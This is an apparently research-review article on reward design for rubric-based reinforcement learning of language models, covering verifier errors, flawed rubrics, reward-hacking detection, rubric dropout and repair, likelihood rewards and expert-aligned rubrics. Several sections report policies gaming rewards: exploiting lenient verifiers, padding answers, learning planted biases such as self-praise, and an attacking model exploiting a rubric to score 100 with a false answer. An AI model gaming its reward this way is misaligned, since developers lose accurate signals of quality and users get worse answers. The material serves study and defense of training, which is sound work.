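A policy can earn a higher rubric score without giving better answers if either the marking or the rubric is faulty. The marking is wrong if the verifier, the model that marks each criterion, credits an answer for something it doesn't do. For example, a criterion might require an answer about ibuprofen to ask about kidney problems, and the verifier might accept an answer that only tells people with kidney problems to be careful. Even if the marking is right, the rubric is incomplete if no criterion covers the maximum dose. A better verifier would fix the marking but not the rubric, so developers need to know which fault they have.

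### Measuring wrong credit

In a May 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated the two faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, then marked the policy's answers to test prompts. Because the verifier and the panel marked the same answers against the same rubrics, any difference between their scores came from the marking.

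Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria rejected by the whole panel / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits the ibuprofen answer's blood-pressure warning (5 points), its questions about kidney problems and other medicines (3 points) and its suggestion to see a pharmacist (2 points). If the whole panel rejects only the 3-point criterion, the rate is 3 out of 10 points, or 30 percent.

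| Training verifier | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of both runs with the weak verifier, most of the new credit was for criteria that the panel considered unmet. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had disagreed with the panel's majority on 17 percent of medical criteria and 24 percent of science criteria. The exploitation rate is much higher than these disagreement rates, probably because newly credited criteria are often borderline and because training favours answers that the verifier overrates. With the weak verifier on medical prompts, larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

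Scores also declined on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The medical policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9 percent and ended at 31.6. Even the weak verifier therefore produced a real improvement, and its policy kept most of it.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' marks with those of medical and science experts, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, gpt-oss-120b scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. Since the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. The rise under the weak verifier is harder to attribute to panel errors, because the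 same panel found no such trend under the strong one.

### What verifiers wrongly accept

The researchers had language models explain and classify all 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs. The examples below apply their three categories to the ibuprofen rubric:

| What the verifier accepts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion with several requirements | 36.0% | The answer asks about kidney problems but not about other medicines |
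| Something implied but never stated | 34.6% | The answer advises care when combining the medicines but doesn't mention blood pressure |
| A related point in place of the required one | 29.4% | The answer says a pharmacist can advise on the dose, but not on alternatives |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. In the largest subgroup, 32.9 percent of all cases, the criterion combined two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria in two takes little effort and would probably help with any verifier.

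*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether credit depends on the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but the judge credits an answer that only notes that guidelines differ between regions.

One test took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything needed to meet the credited criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 percent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and left the required content in place, GPT-4o-mini credited 93.1 percent and GPT-5.4-mini credited 95.0 percent. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but a person can check a sample of the edits, and the test is easy to repeat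 with any verifier before training.

A single scoring error can make GRPO reinforce an answer it would otherwise have made less likely. Suppose two answers about ibuprofen score 9 points each for giving the blood-pressure warning and avoiding the bad advice, and two others score 6 each without the warning. The average is 7.5, so training makes the two weaker answers less likely. If the verifier wrongly gives one of them 3 points for asking about kidney problems and other medicines, its score rises to 9 and the average to 8.25. Training then reinforces that answer as strongly as the two that gave the warning.

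Verifiers differ most on difficult criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.7 to 84.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### When the rubric is at fault

To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with the original model's. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. When it judged the answers without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

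| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy learned to cover more of what the rubrics listed, but its answers became longer, less relevant and less accurate. Overall quality fell more than twice as much with the weak verifier as with the stronger one, so a stronger verifier reduced the problem but did not solve it.

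However, the instructions for the judges without rubrics somewhat favoured the original model's short answers. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one, which is a sensible standard for medical advice. The same policy had also gained about 10 points on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, and its overall rating without rubrics fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts. The evidence that the policy lost accuracy and focus is strong, but people would have to compare the answers to settle whether it became worse overall.

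Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the decline came from rubrics whose criteria mostly reward an answer for including particular content. During training, the share of these criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share it met of criteria requiring correctness or the absence of a fault fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the content criteria tended to produce longer answers (correlation 0.53) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect barely changed with the content score, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

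The researchers call this evidence correlational because all these quantities changed together during training, and something else about training could have caused the decline. Testing the explanation would require training policies on rubrics with a different balance of criteria. Adding penalties may not be enough, since pitfall criteria did not help in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

A rubric can also reward something false. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One calls for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence includes no prevention trials and doesn't give one. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", confusing missing evidence with evidence of no effect. Another model, instructed to exploit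 the rubric, gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

Across 150 such tasks, the attacking model exploited between 8 and 26 percent of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. The rate also depends heavily on how the checking model is set up to decide what counts as dishonest. On a harder set of 45 tasks, three configurations of the checking model gave exploitation rates of 33.3, 66.7 and 75.6 percent for the same rubrics and answers. The comparison between rubric writers is therefore more useful than any single rate. Rewarding the wrong thing seems to do more harm than leaving something out. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which reversing the criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics caused a more gradual decline.

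### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
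2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers when it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate the same average for the same answers with the rubric removed from the instructions.
4. Subtract the average from step 2 from the average in step 3.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap of zero would mean the rubric no longer changes how likely the policy is to write these answers. During useful training the gap moves towards zero, and developers can stop training when the gap levels off or reverses.

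The gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. Two curves that rise through most of training will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training verifier's score kept rising until the end or close to it. With the weak verifier on medical prompts, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score across three policy sizes, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training verifier's peak.

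The signal would be useless if the answers written with the rubric also deteriorated, because the two sets of probabilities could then converge on bad answers. In both runs with the weak verifier, the panel's scores for these answers did not decline during training. On a scale from 0 to 1, they stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled, so longer answers don't explain the signal.

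But the gap can't show what a rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end, although the panel preferred the original model when it judged without rubrics.

### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all the judge's biases or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem with CHERRL, a test environment in which they plant the bias themselves. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, and another checks for a planted feature:

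reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers planted four preferences, one at a time: particular words, a warm closing, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. For each preference, they trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, for a total of eight runs. They counted hacking as having begun once the planted bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Because the exact step depends on the thresholds for these two conditions, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent step.

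| Planted preference | Dataset | Start of hacking | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | HealthBench | Step 68 | 1.02 | Step 75 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | Step 91 | 0.91 | Step 86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 132 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | Step 301 | 0.86 | Step 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | Step 460 | 0.57 | Step 454 |
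| Self-praise | VerInstruct | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 482 |
| Warm closing | VerInstruct | Never | – | – |
| Three-part format | HealthBench | Never | – | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 10 percent of good answers and 20 percent of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 1/9 and 1/4, and their ratio is 0.44. When a feature is equally common in good and poor answers, training on the rubric does little to discourage it, so the policy can find the bonus early. When it is more common in poor answers, the rubric score discourages it and the policy takes longer to find the bonus. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it held when the team changed the size of the bonus in two of the settings. Wang and colleagues think the policy never found the other two biases because warm closings are rare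 in VerInstruct answers and the rigid format is rare in medical ones.

A pilot run of 200 steps would have missed three of the six cases, including both cases of self-praise, which did serious damage. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. On VerInstruct, self-praise lowered the score on the instruction-following test IFBench from 31.7 to 23.7 but did not lower the Arena-Hard score. The step counts won't transfer to other projects, because a bonus of half the maximum rubric score is a much clearer target than most natural biases.

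The team also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, and counts how often it appears at different steps to narrow down when the increase began. Its estimates were within 16 steps in five of the six runs. In the other, it was 82 steps late in detecting the three-part format, which spread so gradually that its start ranged from step 301 to 443 depending on the threshold. Simpler monitors that judged 16 fixed checkpoints separately missed three of the six cases.

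The agent cost about five cents per run, so developers could easily use it to choose which checkpoint to return to. But all six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. Its explanations also need checking, because in the run where the judge rewarded particular words on HealthBench, the agent dated the change well but wrongly described it as an increase in length.

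### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. If opening with a bulleted summary satisfies "well organised" on one prompt, it probably does so on thousands of others. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random part of each rubric, often 30 or 50 percent, at every training step. All answers to the same prompt must be scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their scores. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

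Suppose the better answer in one pair leads on a single criterion worth 5 points, and the better answer in another pair leads on five criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, the lead disappears half the time in the first pair but only 3 percent of the time in the second. Dropout therefore rewards broad improvements more reliably than tricks that satisfy one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

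They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate them on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard: peak | HealthBench-Hard: steps 400–600 | ResearchQA: peak | ResearchQA: steps 400–600 |
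|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak, and it reduced but did not prevent the decline from over-optimisation that followed. On ResearchQA, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much better policy than continuing to step 600 with dropout. Dropout is most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

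The largest gains over ordinary training were 7.0 points on ResearchQA, with the 8-billion-parameter policy, and 3.0 points on HealthBench-Hard, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Nearly every result comes from a single run. In the one setting where the team repeated the 50 percent dropout run, the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 percent on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 23.2 percent without dropout. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, though this is less likely for the ResearchQA gain.

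On HealthBench-Hard, dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers' marks varied most also did worse, scoring 27.0 percent against 28.2. The policy may be learning to exploit these criteria, so DR Tulu's practice of keeping the criteria with the most varied marks calls for caution.

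Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria repeat it and ordinary dropout gives each an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six reported comparisons, but ordinary dropout scored higher in an earlier pair of runs in the repeated setting.

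### Repairing the marking and the rubric

Dropout does not fix the underlying faults. To reduce wrong credit, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three marks for each criterion and count only the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. An answer that omits the required question about location then gets little credit, even if the judge is generous about whether it satisfies the criterion. Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with an ordinary judge. The method also revises the rubric and adds a second reward for facts that another model can recover from the answer, so the three marks may account for only part of the gain.

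For faults in the rubric, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduce RubricArmor, which attacks each rubric before training begins:

1. An attacking model writes an answer with a serious flaw that should still pass every criterion.
2. The verifier checks that the answer earns full marks. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
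3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The verifier checks that the flawed answer now loses marks, and a reviewing model checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the repair adds a criterion for the city's location.

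On nine sets of comparisons, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the original rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing actual flawed answers. On one of the benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement didn't come from much longer lists.

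Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small policies with GRPO, using rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the team did not track a stronger judge's score during training, whereas the dropout study did.

The repairs also cover only the flaws that the attacking model generates. A new criterion about the location of Paris won't catch a false claim about its population. The same underlying model writes, attacks and repairs the rubric, so it may miss the same kind of mistake each time. It might help to use a different model for the attack, or to add flawed answers from the policy once training has begun.

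## Rewards from reference answers and expert examples

Good answers already exist for many tasks, such as scenes by novelists and physicians' replies to patients, but they don't come with a rule for scoring other answers. A verifier can compare an answer with a reference answer if all correct answers share some fact or number, but two good essays on the same subject may not share a single sentence.

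Developers can always fine-tune a policy on the good answers, so making a reward from those answers is worth the extra effort only if it produces a better policy.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

A likelihood reward scores the policy's reasoning by how probable it makes the reference answer. After the policy writes its reasoning for a prompt, the training program appends the reference answer and calculates the probability the policy gives to each token of that answer. If the reference answer contains a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, reasoning that mentions blood pressure should make those words more probable than reasoning about stomach upsets would.

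The calculation takes one pass through the network and needs no judge. The policy doesn't even have to write an answer of its own. But the token probabilities still have to be combined into one number, and the method of combining them matters a great deal for long answers:

| Reward | Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 | 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.18 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
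| Mean of the probabilities | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Logarithm of the product | −1.71 | −139 |
| Average logarithm per token | −0.57 | −0.69 |

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards, several of which come from earlier methods, in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of the token probabilities, which is the probability that the policy would write exactly the reference answer. On average, this equals a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, but it is less noisy. If the probability is 0.18, the policy receives 0.18 every time instead of receiving 1 in about 18 of every 100 attempts. With 200 tokens, however, the product is so small that a computer using 32-bit numbers would round it to zero, so all reasoning would earn the same reward and the policy would learn nothing.

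RLPR (Yu et al., 2025) uses the mean token probability, which doesn't shrink as answers get longer but hardly reacts to a single very improbable token. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 also have a mean of 0.6, although the policy has almost ruled out the last token. If that token is the maximum dose, the mean hides a serious error. By contrast, the average logarithm falls from −0.57 to −2.37.

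Logarithms also keep the reward usable for long answers. Doubling a token's probability adds the same amount to the log-probability whether it rises from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.4 to 0.8. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning also maximise log-probability, which is part of its appeal as a reward.

JEPO, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the logarithm of the average probability that a group of reasoning attempts gives the reference answer. If two attempts give it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the average is 0.26 and its logarithm is −1.35, whereas averaging the two logarithms would give −2.30. Each attempt's reward is the difference it makes to the group's value. Without the better attempt, the value would be −3.91, so that attempt's reward is 2.56. Without the worse one, it would be −0.69, so that attempt's reward is −0.65.

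### Long answers and the claim of universality

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with short answers, and on proofs and general requests with long answers. The next table gives some results for Qwen-2.5-3B. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability, so an average of −0.57 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.77. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns a higher probability to the reference text.

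| Training | Mathematics: most probable tokens | Mathematics: sampled tokens | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 2.77 | 5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 55.9% | 55.4% | – | – |
| Product (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4% | 47.3% | 2.78 | 10 |
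| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 2.77 | 5 |
| Average log-probability | 56.1% | 42.5% | 2.78 | 9 |
| JEPO | – | – | 2.78 | 14 |

On mathematics, all the likelihood rewards worked about as well as the correctness reward when the policy always wrote its most probable token. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the log-probability reward fell 11 points behind the correctness reward. The log-probability reward is very low when the policy gives the right answer a probability near zero, so the policy learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes selects a wrong one.

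On proofs, the product reward produced no improvement, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-probability rewards matched fine-tuning, but they did so by reducing the reasoning to five tokens of formatting. Training on a log-probability reward makes useful reasoning more probable and also directly raises the probability of the reference answer. Without the reasoning, only the direct effect remains, which is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning.

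Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that even before training, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning, which may be why the reasoning began to shorten. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. Fine-tuning the model first to give reference answers after its reasoning kept the length stable, but the final policy only matched fine-tuning.

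A long answer also contains many words that no amount of reasoning could predict. If good reasoning raises the probability of five important tokens from 0.1 to 0.5 in a 200-token answer, the average log-probability rises by only 0.04, and arbitrary choices of wording can easily outweigh that gain.

Log-probability rewards give a usable training signal for both verifiable and non-verifiable tasks, but the results support Kwiatkowski and colleagues' description of them as a universal method only in that sense. On long answers, they added nothing to fine-tuning and took more compute, and the mean-probability reward did almost as well. The main long-answer results measure only the probability the policies assign to the reference texts, so they don't show whether the policies write better proofs or advice.

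More training might change this. Tang and colleagues reported that JEPO eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, with roughly ten times as much training and larger batches. But developers who have good long answers and a limited budget should probably try fine-tuning first.

### Showing the reference to a judge

A judge can recognise that two differently worded answers make the same point, which a likelihood reward does poorly. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested how much a reference answer helps a judge choose between two others. They used 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as judges, mostly with references from the stronger GPT-4o, and compared the verdicts with human choices on five datasets:

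| Instructions to the judge | Reference answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Older prompt | None | 72.3% |
| Older prompt | Written by the judge | 73.3% |
| Older prompt | Written by GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| New prompt | None | 73.7% |
| RefMatch: choose the answer more similar to the reference | Written by GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval: use the reference to check facts and quality | Written by GPT-4o | 79.1% |

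Adding GPT-4o's answer to the older prompt helped only a little. RefEval gives the judge more explicit instructions to check facts against the reference, consider how the reference meets the request, and discourage content that goes beyond it. The improvement from 72.3 to 79.1 percent includes 1.4 points that the new prompt achieved without a reference, so the reference and the instructions for using it account for the other 5.4.

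The benefit also depended on the task. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, RefEval was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for the best prompt without a reference. References also made the judges agree more often, on 81.4 percent of pairs instead of 76.6 percent. That makes the reward less dependent on the choice of judge, but a mistake in the reference could mislead all the judges in the same way.

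Shi and colleagues then used the judging method in training. They first fine-tuned two models on reference answers from DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote new answers and compared them using the reference answer. Shi and colleagues trained each model on its own comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

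After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval and 58.7 on Arena-Hard, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0 and 74.1. Shi and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those from training with a fine-tuned reward model. On average, the two models scored about 20 points higher on AlpacaEval and 17 points higher on Arena-Hard than after fine-tuning alone, but only 5.3 and 3.6 points higher than models trained the same way but without references in the judge's prompt. Most of the gain over fine-tuning therefore came from training on comparisons of the model's own answers.

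This may be why the method beat fine-tuning when log-probability rewards did not. The policy writes complete answers and learns to avoid its own faults, whereas a likelihood reward never scores an answer the policy wrote. However, the two studies used different measures, and part of the gain could reflect the preferences of the language models that grade AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

### When judges prefer the model to the expert

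Language models' taste can differ from that of expert writers. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) took published computer-science papers, removed a section such as the abstract or introduction, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the section and which judged it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served in both roles. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position bias can't explain the result. When they marked the sections with rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the model's version scored higher every time.

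This is a fault in the judges only if the originals are better. Li and colleagues chose high-quality papers and assumed that the originals were better, but reported no test in which people compared them with the replacements. The rubrics provide some support for the assumption. They listed claims and results from across the paper, so a section scored higher if it summarised the whole paper and lower if it left details to other sections. An introduction that follows such a rubric will repeat much of the rest of the paper.

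The team's remedy was to use expert texts to correct the instructions for writing rubrics:

1. A model writes a competing version of each expert passage.
2. Another model follows the current instructions to write a rubric for the passage, based on its context.
3. A judge scores both versions with the rubric. The expert's score minus the model's score is the gap.
4. An optimiser model sees the gap and the cases where the rubrics failed, and revises the instructions to make the gap larger.
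5. After several revisions, the team keeps the best instructions and uses the resulting rubrics as rewards for training a policy.

The revised instructions have a length limit, so the optimiser can't keep adding requirements. The team also told the optimiser to find real differences in quality and avoid superficial signs of who wrote the text. Once the policy has improved, the procedure can start again with the policy's new answers. Li and colleagues call the method RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics.

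A first test used 52 sections from 13 papers. On papers the optimiser had not seen, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. Three quarters of the change in the gap between them came from the fall in the model's score. The new rubrics gave credit for keeping to the section's purpose, selecting what matters and being brief.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on three writing tasks, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 scored the results using the learned rubrics, on a scale where the expert's text gets 10:

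| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a missing section of a paper | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Writing a section of a Wikipedia article | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The scores are hard to interpret because the rubrics are part of the method. For the paper task, the team learned three sets of rubrics in succession, trained on the first two and reported the lowest of the three scores:

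| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, the policy scored above the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, but much worse than before on the next set. A second round corrected that drop. On the third set, which is the fairest test because the policy never trained on it, its score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, matching Claude Opus 5.5.

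Eight of the ten tested models scored higher than the experts on the second set of rubrics. The team had learned these rubrics by comparing expert texts with texts the policy wrote after its first round of training, so they probably describe that policy's faults better than good writing.

Training also changed the stories in ways the rubrics did not capture. The experts' sentences averaged 17 words, the untrained model's 13, and the trained policy's 27. The trained policy also wrote fewer, longer paragraphs. Li and colleagues added a program that compared such features with those of the expert's text, and multiplied the reward by the result. The average sentence length fell to 20 words, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

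The Wikipedia result was much weaker, and Li and colleagues suspect that the policy or its training judge wasn't capable enough. Even with the learned rubrics, a judge based on Qwen3.5-27B scored another model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the experts', while the stronger judges tested favoured the experts. A better rubric therefore still requires a capable judge. The Wikipedia task also gave the policy only a title and a heading, so it had to supply the facts from memory, and training on writing quality is unlikely to improve its recall.

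Meta first described the work on its research blog in September 2026, and Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed that "we've solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence for this claim was 38 judgements. In blind comparisons of texts from the trained and untrained models, the researchers preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 judgements on sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 on stories.

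Margins this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the raters had developed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove, so outside readers might have chosen differently. The comparison is good evidence that the policy improved on its starting point. However, it left out the expert originals and the leading models, so it can't show that the policy writes as well as an expert or better than the models it beats on the learned rubrics.

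### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

RL-XAR doesn't need anyone to compare answers. It uses the expert texts as demonstrations and assumes that each is better than whatever the policy writes. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the optimiser's revisions with reinforcement learning, so that the rubric writer and the policy trained at the same time.

The rubric writer's reward is the expert's score minus the policy's. Suppose one rubric gives the expert's continuation of a story 7 and the policy's 5, while another gives them 6 and 8. The rewards are 2 and −2, so GRPO makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics like the first. The policy trains to score well on the current rubrics, so as it corrects one fault, the rubric writer has to find another. Generative adversarial networks work similarly, with one network producing images, for example, and a second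 learning to distinguish them from real ones.

On the story task, this raised the policy's score from 2.8 to 6.0. The version with fixed rubrics reached 8.2, but the test used the rubrics that version had trained on, so the comparison favours it. Results for the simultaneous version are preliminary and cover only one task.

Its main risk is that the gap rewards any difference between expert and model text, whether or not it concerns quality. The expert stories came from old books in the public domain, so a rubric that rewarded old-fashioned vocabulary might separate them very well from a model's stories, and the policy would then learn to use that vocabulary. If the gap closes, the policy may now write as well as the experts, or the judge may be too weak to detect the remaining differences. Only a stronger judge or human readers could determine which explanation is right.

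### One good answer among many

A reference answer shows one way to do a task well, but not how far another answer can depart from it and still be good. One pharmacist might suggest paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, while another might first ask about the user's kidneys. If the dataset contains only the paracetamol reply, a likelihood reward favours reasoning that leads to paracetamol, even if the question about kidneys is just as useful. RefEval's instruction to discourage content beyond the reference can also penalise the kidney question.

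Rubrics can have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested the effect of showing the rubric writer the expert's text as well as its context. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the expert's lead over the model on unseen papers grew from 1.79 to 2.49 points. Some of the increase may come from better criteria, but some probably comes from requirements that only the expert's own text was likely to meet.

Several references by different experts would show more of the range of good answers but cost more. Ranked anchor answers also add poorer examples. RL-XAR learns general criteria from many expert texts, so its reward depends less on any one of them, although a style that none of those experts used may still score badly. Before training, developers can check for this problem by collecting a few good answers that differ sharply from the reference and seeing whether the reward ranks them above mediocre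 answers that resemble the reference.

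## Proposals for one reward model for both kinds of task

Developers usually reward a general-purpose assistant differently for solving equations, deriving formulas and giving advice. Several groups have proposed a single reward model for all these tasks, but they mean different things by the term.

In the most ambitious sense, "one reward model" means shared weights, where one trained model scores every answer, from a proof to a poem. A more modest sense is a shared recipe, where developers train a separate reward model for each kind of task but follow the same procedure. The least demanding sense is a shared interface. The training program sends every answer to one service and gets a number back, and the service passes sums to a program, derivations to a verifier and poems to a judge.

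Evidence that one training recipe works for both kinds of task doesn't show that one model can score both. The recipe might produce a good judge of proofs and a separate good judge of poems, even if a single model trained on both did neither job well. If one model scores everything, a weakness in it can also affect every task, whereas a shared interface simplifies the software but leaves the rewards separate.

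### Meta's RLLM

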